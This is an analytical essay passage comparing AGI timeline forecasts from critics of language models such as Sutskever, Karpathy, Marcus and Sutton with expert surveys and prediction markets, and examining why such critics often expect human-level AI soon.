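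One reply is that people only seem to learn quickly because evolution has already given them most of what they need. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, but not for mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. People learn those quickly too, so he concludes that they have a better general method of learning. The argument rules out an inborn talent for coding, but it doesn't show how long researchers will need to find the general method, which evolution may have taken a very long time to produce.

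Sutskever also expects developers to make more use of value functions, which let Sutton's agents learn before the final result comes in. He thinks this will make training more efficient, but he says developers could do anything a value function does without one, only more slowly. He believes a deeper principle explains human learning and has opinions about what it is, but he told Patel that circumstances made it hard to discuss. Outsiders can therefore test his criticism of current models but not his ideas for fixing them.

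Evidence for the diagnosis has been mixed this year. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when run with the harness that preserves its reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models built this way generalise dramatically worse than people. But the games are small and predictable, and Sutskever's complaint was about the gap between test scores and messy work.

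### What "5 to 20 years" refers to

Patel asked Sutskever when a system would arrive that can learn as well as a human and, as a result, become superhuman. Sutskever answered, "I think like 5 to 20" years, or between late 2030 and 2045. He gave no probabilities, so it is unclear whether the range covers nearly everything he considers plausible or only the middle of it.

Sutskever's forecast is for an AI that can learn jobs, not one that already knows them. He argues that even a person isn't an AGI in the usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn on the job. He imagines releasing something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who could train as a programmer or a doctor. AI that already does every job would come later, by however long the training takes. Patel thinks the training could be short, since copies of one model could learn different jobs at the same time and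 pool the results. Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible, but expects competing companies to specialise.

He also doubts that finding the missing idea requires the largest amounts of computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was trained on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. That makes an early date easier to believe, because a small group could make the discovery, but it isn't evidence of how soon anyone will.

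### What Safe Superintelligence has disclosed

Sutskever's company, SSI, had published no research by late August 2026. For most of its two years, its website held little more than a mission statement and a hiring link, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Investors still valued the company at $32 billion in 2025.

In July 2026 Nvidia invested in SSI after what the companies called rare access to its research. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) quotes Sutskever as saying SSI has research that deserves to be scaled. That is a stronger claim than he made to Patel eight months earlier, when he said he had promising ideas and wanted to find out whether they were right. The deal should give SSI ten times as much computing power within a year. According to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап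 экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, Sutskever said the work concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions, which is the only hint in either report about its content. Neither report mentions a change to his estimate of 5 to 20 years.

Rumours of a first model followed in August. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, which has a stake in SSI, wrote that he had access to an unnamed model that would be the most important release of the year. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported speculation that SSI's model keeps learning while people use it, but had no confirmation of a launch. If such a model appears and works, it will be the first public evidence for Sutskever's approach. If it is a language model, as the headline suggests, it would also somewhat weaken the idea of a clean break with language models.

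### Karpathy's list of missing pieces

Karpathy gave his estimate of "about a decade" in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought AGI was "at least a decade away", which turns a central guess into a minimum.

In *Andrej Karpathy*, he explained to Patel why he expected a "decade of agents", meaning agents that an employer would take on like an intern or an employee. He defines AGI as he remembers OpenAI defining it in its early days, as a system that can do any economically valuable task, including physical work, at least as well as a person. He complains that people now quietly leave out physical work and count only knowledge work, which he guesses is 10% to 20% of the economy. By his definition, AGI could therefore take longer than the ten years he gives for agents.

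Karpathy's list of what agents lack includes plain intelligence, the ability to handle images and other media properly, the ability to operate a computer, and continual learning. He and Patel discussed continual learning in the most detail. Patel estimated that the open model Llama 3 retains about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training text, while each token in a current conversation takes up about 320 kilobytes of the model's temporary memory, roughly 35 million times as much. Storage is a crude measure of learning, but Karpathy agreed with the general picture, comparing the weights to a "hazy recollection" of the internet and the conversation to short-term memory.

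Models lack a way to move information from their context window into their weights. Karpathy suspects that people do something like this during sleep. A model might do it by reviewing the day's conversations with a user, writing itself practice examples, and training a small set of extra weights for that user.

Karpathy is also scathing about reinforcement learning as companies practise it. If a model makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem and three reach the right answer, training reinforces every step in those three, including the wrong turns. A person would look back and work out which parts had helped. A good value function is supposed to fix this weakness, so Sutton and Karpathy see the same fault. But Karpathy doubts that people use reinforcement learning much for intellectual problems.

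They disagree much more about where to start. Karpathy answers Sutton's appeal to animals by noting that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so evolution must have built in a great deal. He regards training on internet text as a "crappy" but practical substitute for evolution. He learned this at OpenAI, where he worked on agents that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse but started from nothing and almost never stumbled on a reward. Developers have since built computer-using agents on top of language models, and those agents can at least get started.

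Karpathy criticizes current models but still expects to build on them. He guessed that in ten years the leading systems would probably still be giant neural networks trained by gradient descent. His evidence is a small experiment in which he rebuilt a digit-reading network that LeCun had trained in 1989. Updating it with 33 years of better algorithms halved the error, and further gains took more data and computation. He expects the next decade to go the same way, with everything improving at once and no single breakthrough dominating. One could reasonably read his ten-year estimate as a forecast for the mainstream approach that allows time to fix its many problems.

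### What Karpathy changed his mind about

In that interview Karpathy gave a reason his timelines were longer than those of many people at AI companies. They expect AI to speed up AI research, but he had found models poor at writing code that nobody had written before. While he was writing nanochat, a compact program for building a small chatbot, he deliberately left out a standard component for coordinating eight chips, and the models kept trying to add it.

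In November 2025 Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and in December the proportions reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He said this was because agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month, though he still complained of their conceptual errors and bloated code. He also said that agents need human judgement, taste and ideas, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*.

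In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text. Observer's *Dario Amodei Hires OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy in Major Talent Win* (2026) quotes his new manager as saying that Karpathy would build a team to use Claude "to accelerate pretraining research itself". Seven months earlier he had cited language models' weakness at this kind of work as a reason to expect slower progress. By October, in a post covered by Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he was describing a small group of professionals who feel "the vertigo of the curve going vertical".

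None of these reports gives a new date for AGI, but anyone who quotes "a decade" as Karpathy's present view is relying on an argument whose main support he has largely abandoned. Other evidence also suggests that progress has sped up. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, according to the forecaster Eli Lifland, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Karpathy now works for a company that benefits when people believe in rapid progress, which is a reason to give his newer remarks somewhat less weight than his change of working habits.

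Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also thinks AGI still needs breakthroughs, but in 2026 he called it possible within five years, or by about 2031. These views are consistent if he expects the breakthroughs to come quickly and to be added to existing models. Still, calling AGI possible commits him to very little, and as with Karpathy, his employer's interests may influence what he says.

### Marcus and the case for symbols

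Marcus's diagnosis is much older than language models. In the late 1990s he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. A person who sees 0010 become 0010 and 1100 become 1100 will guess that the rule is "copy the number". The network copied new even numbers well but failed on odd ones, tending to turn 1111 into 1110.

The learning rule multiplies every change to a weight by that weight's input. The last digit was always 0 in training, so the weights leading from it never changed, and the network learned that the last digit of the answer is always 0. A symbolic program with the instruction "output x" works for any number, seen or unseen, because x is a variable.

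Today's models were trained on plenty of odd numbers and would pass this test. Marcus thinks they fail in a related way on problems outside their training data, and that more data widens the range they can handle without removing the failure. He proposes neurosymbolic AI, which uses neural networks for perception and symbols for rules, facts and an explicit model of the situation. In 2020 he set out a programme with four ingredients: a hybrid architecture, a large stock of prior knowledge, reasoning that can use it, and models of how situations develop. The programme has no schedule or working system. Goertzel's Hyperon is one attempt to build something along these lines.

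Marcus's hybrid proposal is broad enough that many kinds of success would count in its favour. When companies connect language models to code interpreters, he can say that they have added symbols, and he claimed vindication again when Astra wrote its notes in logical form. He has a point, since many engineers once hoped larger networks alone would be enough. But the companies he criticises have made very fast progress while adopting the hybrid he predicted.

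### Marcus's forecasts and bets

Marcus's most famous claim is the title of his March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He attached no date to it. ChatGPT came out that November and GPT-4 the following March, so the claim was wrong as a forecast of stalled progress, but it has been more accurate as a forecast that models would keep making things up.

Marcus's dated forecasts have held up well when read literally. In early 2024 he predicted that the year would bring several models at about the level of GPT-4 and no huge leap beyond it. GPT-5 did not arrive until August 2025, but o3, previewed in December 2024, scored much higher on Chollet's puzzles and was a bigger advance than his prediction suggested. He also correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, though hardly any forecasters had expected it to.

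The two public bets are more useful because they have conditions for winning. In May 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000. Marcus listed five things he predicted AI would still be unable to do in 2029, including following the plot of a film, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description. Musk would win if AI managed three of them, but he never accepted the bet.

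Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, accepted a bet with Marcus at the end of 2024. They agreed on ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. He put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, with the money going to charity. Neither bet has reached its deadline.

The terms of the bet favour Marcus. Three of the ten tasks are writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help. Brundage needs eight successes, so he would lose even if AI did the other seven tasks perfectly. The odds also favour Marcus, because Brundage comes out ahead on average only if the chance of eight successes is above 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91%. Even someone who gives AI an 80% chance of managing eight of the ten by the end of 2027 would do better on average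 taking Marcus's side.

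## The forecasts compared with each other and with surveys

The critics' headline forecasts are similar. LeCun says five to ten years, Chollet said five, Karpathy says about ten, and Sutskever's range starts at five. The table shows what each of them was forecasting, with the easier targets first. Calendar years are calculated from the date of each remark. The table omits Goertzel's forecast of ten years from about 2007 and Hawkins's forecast of five years from December 2014 because both periods have passed.

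| Person | Date said | Target | Condition | Earliest date | Central date | Probability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | April 2026 | Being convinced of a good path | "At the very best" | By 2031 | None | No |
| LeCun | March 2025 | His kind of system working at small scale | None stated | 2028 | None; by 2030 | No |
| Carmack | September 2023 | Prototype with a toddler's general intelligence | Loose company goal | None | About 2030 | No |
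| Hawkins | Early 2025 | Monty finished, for others to build on | None stated | None | None; before 2045 | No |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that work like an employee | None stated | None | About 2035 | No |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person | None stated | Late 2030 | None; up to 2045 | No |
| LeCun | December 2025 | Human level, or perhaps dog level | Most optimistic case | 2030 to 2035 | None; perhaps 2045 or later | No |
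| LeCun | January 2025 | Human-level AI | Plan succeeds and meets no obstacles | 2030 or 2031 | None | No |
| LeCun | March 2024 | Complete human-level system | None stated | 2034 | "Probably much more" than a decade | No |
| Sutton | March 2025 | Someone able to create human-like intelligence | None stated | 25% by 2030 | 2040 | Yes |
| Hawkins | 2019 | AGI | None stated | None | None; by 2039, in a listener's summary | No |
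| Chollet | August 2025 | AGI | None reported | None | About 2030 | No |
| Chollet | September 2026 | AGI | None reported | None | Presumably before 2030 | No |
| Goertzel | 2026 | Human-level AGI | None stated | 2027 | 2029 | No |
| Marcus | November 2025 | AGI | None stated | After 2027 | Probably after 2029 | No |
| Hawkins | March 2021 | Robots that can build a habitat on Mars | None stated | None | About 2100 | No |

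LeCun's forecast of five to ten years is a best case, and it may refer only to a machine as clever as a dog. Sutskever's five years is the early end of a range that extends to 2045. Karpathy's ten years is for agents that could do an office job, not for AGI as he defines it.

Excluding best-case forecasts and forecasts of easier targets, only three people have given a central date for human-level AI. Goertzel's is 3 years ahead, Chollet's was 5 and Sutton's was 15. Only Chollet's fell in the five-to-ten-year band, at its lower edge, and he has since shortened his forecast.

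### What Sutton's odds imply for 2035

Sutton is the only critic whose forecast lets readers estimate the chance for a year he did not mention. In March 2025 he told BetaKit that the chance of success was one in four by 2030 and 50/50 by 2040. The estimate assumes that the chance is the same in every year up to 2030, and the same in every year of the following decade.

1. The chance that nobody succeeds by 2030 is 75%. If p is the yearly chance, (1 − p)⁵ = 0.75, so 1 − p = 0.944 and p is about 5.6%.
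2. The chance that nobody succeeds by 2040 is 50%. Getting there from 75% means that 0.50 ÷ 0.75, or two-thirds, of the remaining chance of failure survives ten more years. The tenth root of two-thirds is 0.960, so the yearly chance after 2030 is about 4.0%.
3. The chance of failure up to 2035 is 0.75 × 0.960⁵, or about 0.61. The chance of success by 2035 is therefore about 39%.

On a ten-year view, then, Sutton thinks human-level AI is more likely not to arrive than to arrive.

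The yearly chance also drops after 2030, which is odd for someone who bases his dates on computing power getting cheaper. If the first period runs to the end of 2030 instead of the beginning, its yearly chance falls to about 4.8%, but a smaller drop remains. Most likely he picked round numbers and never compared the two periods.

If nobody has succeeded by March 2027, a 5.6% chance per year over the next three years gives about a 16% chance of success by 2030, so he would have to become more optimistic to repeat his one-in-four forecast then.

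### What the outside forecasts date

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the newest survey. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurately forecasting world events. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast. The AI Futures Project, the small group behind AI 2027, published its latest estimates on 10 November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

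| Forecaster | When | Event | Date with an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists: a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
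| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car and does well on set tests of knowledge and programming | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

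These dates are 71 years apart, and much of the spread comes from differences in the questions. In a single AI Impacts survey, the answers for when machines will do every task better than people and when they will be able to do every job were 56 years apart. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do the first should also be able to do the second, and the researchers say it is unclear why the gap is so large. Karpathy and Chollet might also have given different dates if an interviewer had asked them about occupations instead of AGI.

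Survey results also depend on who answers. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract those who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts suspects that its sample leans the other way in one respect, because staff at the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues it drew names from. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that people underrate the survey partly because an earlier write-up described its methods too briefly, but a response rate of about 10% still allows considerable bias in either direction.

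The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 isn't directly comparable with Sutton's 2040, because it is the experts' median year for AGI if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives an 80% chance of that, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts' upper quartile is 2065, so the chance by then is about 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. The chance reaches 50% between those years, in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the median probability and the median year may come from different people.

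The question also asks what a majority of the panel will agree on, so a panelist who expects colleagues to be slow to recognise AGI should give a later date than they expect for AGI itself. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post launching the panel, thanked the institute for revising a report that had got this framing wrong.

Almost all the forecasts have moved earlier. AI Impacts' main date was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The Metaculus median for the first "general AI system" was 2062 in 2020, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), so it has moved about 30 years earlier in six years. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050. The 2026 answers imply slightly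 more than 40%, though for a different definition. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that forecasts had moved earlier in every group of experts it reviewed, and judged none of them especially reliable.

### Which of them has been right so far

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that something they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

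The largest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts' respondents expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one, though nobody has formally validated it. The 2054 date was twelve years later than the same survey's date for machines that do everything better than people. Both dates could be right, since a machine could outdo people at every task and still fail at a problem they can't solve either, but it seems more likely that respondents answered each question separately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to manage software tasks of 3 hours 24 minutes with 80% reliability by the end of the year. A preview of Claude Mythos reached 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

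That record suggests that the forecasts of 2047 and 2050 are too late, but not by how much, because it is easier for AI to improve its benchmark scores than to do the work of whole professions. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, keeps moving its date back and forth. AI 2027 came out in April 2025. That December, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed the full automation of coding back by about three to five years. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the new dates as May 2031 for coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. In August 2026 the project moved its dates slightly earlier. In November all the project's authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive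 before 2028. A year earlier, Marcus had written that even Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, now agreed with him that AGI would probably not come this decade, but Kokotajlo no longer did.

The newest shift in the forecasts rests mainly on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, and that Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. He uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released comparable figures. The two sides therefore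 rely on evidence about different companies, and outsiders can't check what Anthropic redacted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks timelines should shorten, still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Where each critic stands

Goertzel and Chollet expect human-level AI far sooner than the typical surveyed expert. So does Karpathy, unless the physical work in his definition adds more than about seven years to his ten-year estimate. Sutton's 2040 is only two years before AI Impacts' 2042, but his forecast differs much more from those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. His odds imply about a 48% chance by 2039, compared with 20% (0.8 × 0.25) for theirs. Sutskever's range ends in 2045, before either of the institute's medians but after AI Impacts' date. Hawkins would also be early if the listener's "within 20 years" is accurate.

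Most of these critics expect human-level AI later than the laboratories do. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive who compared the institute's panel with industry leaders, gives 2026 to 2029 as the leaders' dates. Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever all give later dates. Goertzel's 2029 is within the leaders' range, and Chollet's revised date may be. If Todd's rule held over longer periods, which is very uncertain, a leader's four-year forecast from late 2025 would come true between 2029 and 2037, so Karpathy's 2035 would also be consistent with the leaders' forecasts.

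LeCun, Carmack and Marcus have not given forecasts precise enough to compare with the others. Carmack has given a date only for a prototype. Marcus rules out the next few years and gives no later date, so he could agree with Metaculus's 2032 or with the survey's 2098. LeCun's "probably much more" than a decade could mean 2040 or 2070. If he means the 2040s, his timeline is roughly the same as that of the average author at an AI conference.

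In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when they expected AGI and whether it needs a fundamental breakthrough. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five, while 52.4% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough. The first three groups total 68 people and the last has 54, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 19 people think that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or is at most five years away. The sample is too small to represent the field, but it shows that researchers without a famous rival design also hold both beliefs.

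## Why critics of language models often expect human-level AI soon

Researchers who think language models will stall lack the most obvious reason to expect human-level AI soon. Goertzel, Chollet and Karpathy nevertheless expect it earlier than most surveyed experts do. These critics may be unusually optimistic, have something to sell, or base their forecasts on their own plans. They may also have reasons for optimism that don't depend on language models. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and the data that could distinguish between them are old and limited.

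### Who ends up with a rival design

Few people would spend a career on a plan for human-level AI, or start a company to build it, if they thought it was fifty years away. Suppose 100 equally well-informed researchers predict dates for human-level AI spread evenly between 5 and 55 years from now, with a median of 30 years. If only the 30 who expect it within 20 years work on it directly, their median will be 12 or 13 years. A journalist who asks only those 30 will hear a typical date less than half as far away as the full group's median, even though nobody has reasoned badly.

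AI Impacts looked for this effect in public forecasts made since 2000, using a collection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. It separated researchers working on AGI from those working on other parts of AI. The medians come from its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and the sample sizes from its *Selection bias from optimistic experts*.

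| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

*Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) reports that about 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. That is about 11 of the 13 statements.

Besides selection, the gap could arise because AGI researchers are too optimistic about their own projects or because they know more. Grace considered whether the shape of the data could distinguish these explanations. Overoptimism might make all their dates, say, half as far away as other researchers' dates. Selection would make their dates look like the optimistic end of the wider field's, and real expertise might produce a narrower range. She concluded that all three would give similar graphs and roughly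 fit the data, though she found it hard to imagine that selection had no effect. AI Impacts treats the gap of about two decades as the most that selection could explain, because other biases would probably push the dates in the same direction.

Forecasts from the 1970s and earlier also suggest that people who make public predictions may expect human-level AI sooner than most of their field. Several people publicly predicted it by dates that have long passed, but most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the 1970s, a group about ten times as large, did not expect it by 2014.

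Selection explains who belongs to a group better than it explains why a member changes their mind. LeCun moved his best-case date earlier while in the same job at Meta, and Chollet shortened his forecast after founding Ndea. Forecasts have also moved earlier in surveys that do not rely on people who volunteer public forecasts. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. The 2,778 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Selection can help explain why Karpathy's date is about twelve years earlier than 2047, but not why the survey's 50% date moved so much earlier in a year.

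### Investors and recruits

A startup that promised human-level AI in forty years would struggle to raise money, because venture funds usually aim to pay their investors back within about ten years. It would also struggle to hire people who want to see the result. Carmack's company openly made a 2030 prototype its goal, and AMI Labs and Safe Superintelligence raised large sums before they had shown a product.

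Money is unlikely to be the main cause, though, given the order of events. Sutton's slides with the one-in-four and even odds are undated, but the programme in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists his talk under the same title on 3 January 2015. He was then a professor, and he joined Carmack's company more than eight years later. LeCun became more cautious in public after he started AMI Labs. Chollet shortened his forecast because language models had improved, a reason that does little to promote a company offering an alternative to them.

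Professors need students and grants too, and one of Sutton's slides advised the audience to consider the possibility of human-level AI when planning their careers. But these broader incentives can also favour long timelines. Marcus, for example, has built a large readership by telling people that AGI is not close.

Another incentive is psychological. It is hard to work for decades on something you don't expect to see finished, and a goal about ten years away is close enough to motivate people while leaving enough time to be believable. This sounds plausible, but nobody can measure the effect from interviews.

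### Forecasting from inside a plan

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know similar projects ran late. Planners add up the steps they know about and leave out the problems nobody has noticed yet.

Sutton presented an early plan for creating AI in his 2015 slides. Robots would generate plenty of experience, and the agent would learn to predict and control what it senses, then use that knowledge to plan. The plan depended on solving one "key technical problem", which was how an agent can learn efficiently, as events happen, about one way of behaving while it follows another. By 2022 the Alberta Plan had twelve stages, and in 2026 Sutton was still waiting for a solution to continual learning. A talk has less room than a paper, so some of the extra stages are just detail, but plans often grow this way once people start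 working on them.

The planning fallacy fits Hawkins's 2014 forecast of under five years very well. LeCun avoids it by saying that his best case assumes no obstacles. Sutton's odds cover success by anyone, so mistakes about his own plan can explain only part of them.

The best-known study of such forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). It draws on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone gave a range and the stated year if someone gave a year with even odds. He counted each survey as one forecast, whatever its size.

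Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 forecasts as expert, and 21 of these (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the other 33 forecasts (39%). Experts often disagreed by fifty years. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had no detectable benefit.

They also tested two popular explanations for the dates people choose. The first is that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. The researchers rejected this because, of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave dates within five years of it. The second is that forecasters choose dates 15 to 25 years away because that is near enough to make their work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their career. The clustering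 of forecasts in that range is weak evidence for this explanation.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the study's public data did not record who was an expert. The researchers had used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one possible answer. As a result, Kurzweil and four other people appeared in both groups, and Goertzel, who has spent his career on AGI, counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the comparison between experts and non-experts was wrong.

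Armstrong repeated the analysis with AI Impacts' four groups and a slightly wider band, and still found some clustering. Among AGI researchers, 54% of forecasts fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. He warned that the data were "incredibly sparse".

Other work on old forecasts is similarly discouraging. AI Impacts notes that, apart from very old ones, older and newer predictions have much the same distribution, which is weak evidence that new information doesn't affect predictions much. Armstrong's later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five predictions, including those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, and found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

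Today's critics don't fit the comfortable-distance theory well. Armstrong's method would put human-level AI 3 years ahead for Goertzel, 5 for Chollet in 2025, 10 for Karpathy, 12 for Sutskever and 15 for Sutton. None of these is in the 16-to-25-year band, and most of these people can expect to be alive when their dates arrive. Sutton's even-odds date was 25 years away when he first gave it, and it is closer now only because he hasn't changed it. For the others, something since the 2012 study has probably shortened their timelines.

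### Reasons they share with the AI companies

One shared reason is cheaper computing. Right after giving his odds, Sutton showed a chart on which the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every 18 months. At that rate, $1,000 would buy about 1,000 times as much computing power in 2030 as in 2015, and about 100,000 times as much by 2040.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between progress that takes "grind", or a lot of work and money, and progress that takes new insight. People can predict grind fairly well, but insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve a major open problem. A date based on computing power therefore works only if no new insight is needed, and most of the critics say that one is. Goertzel is the exception because he thinks researchers already have most of the methods. The others need a further claim to support a date, such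 as Sutton's view that cheap computing has repeatedly helped general methods outperform others.

Another shared reason is the success of deep learning, which impressed some critics before language models took off. In 2016, a year before the transformer, Sutton wrote in the abstract of a talk that progress in deep learning and other areas had made understanding intelligence "appear almost within reach" (UBC Computer Science, *The Future of AI*, 2016). LeCun, Sutskever and Karpathy, who all helped to build the field, can without contradiction be impressed by how fast neural networks have improved and still think that predicting text is the wrong way to use them.

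Many of these people have also heard the same arguments at the same events. Hassabis, Sutskever and Elon Musk all attended the 2015 conference where Sutton gave his odds. When critics and company leaders both expect human-level AI within a couple of decades, their opinions are not independent.

The critics may also believe that new ideas now arrive quickly. Astral Codex Ten lists the landmarks on the way to today's models as neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and written reasoning in 2024. The gaps since 1967 are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. These gaps may exaggerate the speed-up, because people tend to remember recent steps in more detail, and turning a language model into a chatbot was a smaller change than inventing deep learning.

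Language models show how far a new method can go in a short time. OpenAI built its first GPT model in 2018, and seven years later systems descended from it reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This gives critics only limited support, because they think those models still aren't close to human-level AI after eight years and enormous spending. V-JEPA appeared in 2024, so eight years of equally rapid progress would take LeCun's method to 2032 without necessarily reaching human-level AI. Progress could be faster, since the chips and much of the software already exist.

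LeCun has another reason, which is less common in the AI companies. He thinks the hard part is reaching the intelligence of a dog, and that language is comparatively easy. On The Information Bottleneck podcast in December 2025, he argued that two small, recently evolved areas of the human brain handle language, and that language models are already good at turning text into internal representations and back. On this view, the language part is largely solved, and AI still lacks the understanding of the world that animals have. Sutton says something similar about squirrels, and Carmack chose a toddler as his prototype.

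Skills that people find easy, such as handling cloth, have often been harder for machines than skills taught in school. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 researchers forecast when AI would manage various tasks. After ChatGPT appeared, AI could write school essays, but it still couldn't fold laundry or beat people at the video game Angry Birds.

A machine with a dog's understanding might need more than a language model to reach human level. Chimpanzees are cleverer than dogs in many ways and still have no science. Language models learned from text that people wrote using all of their intelligence, so their fluency is poor evidence that language is a small addition to an animal mind. If connecting words to a world model turns out to be the difficult part, LeCun's date for a dog-like machine could be right and human-level AI could still come decades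 later.

### Four designs and one missing idea

LeCun, Sutton, Chollet and Hawkins each name a different key idea that the field lacks. If it lacks only one, at least three of the four are wrong about what it is.

The four plans have similar headline dates, although the designs are at different stages and face different problems. That would be a coincidence if the dates came from the plans. The dates may instead come from the shared reasons for optimism, or from the appeal of a goal about ten years away.

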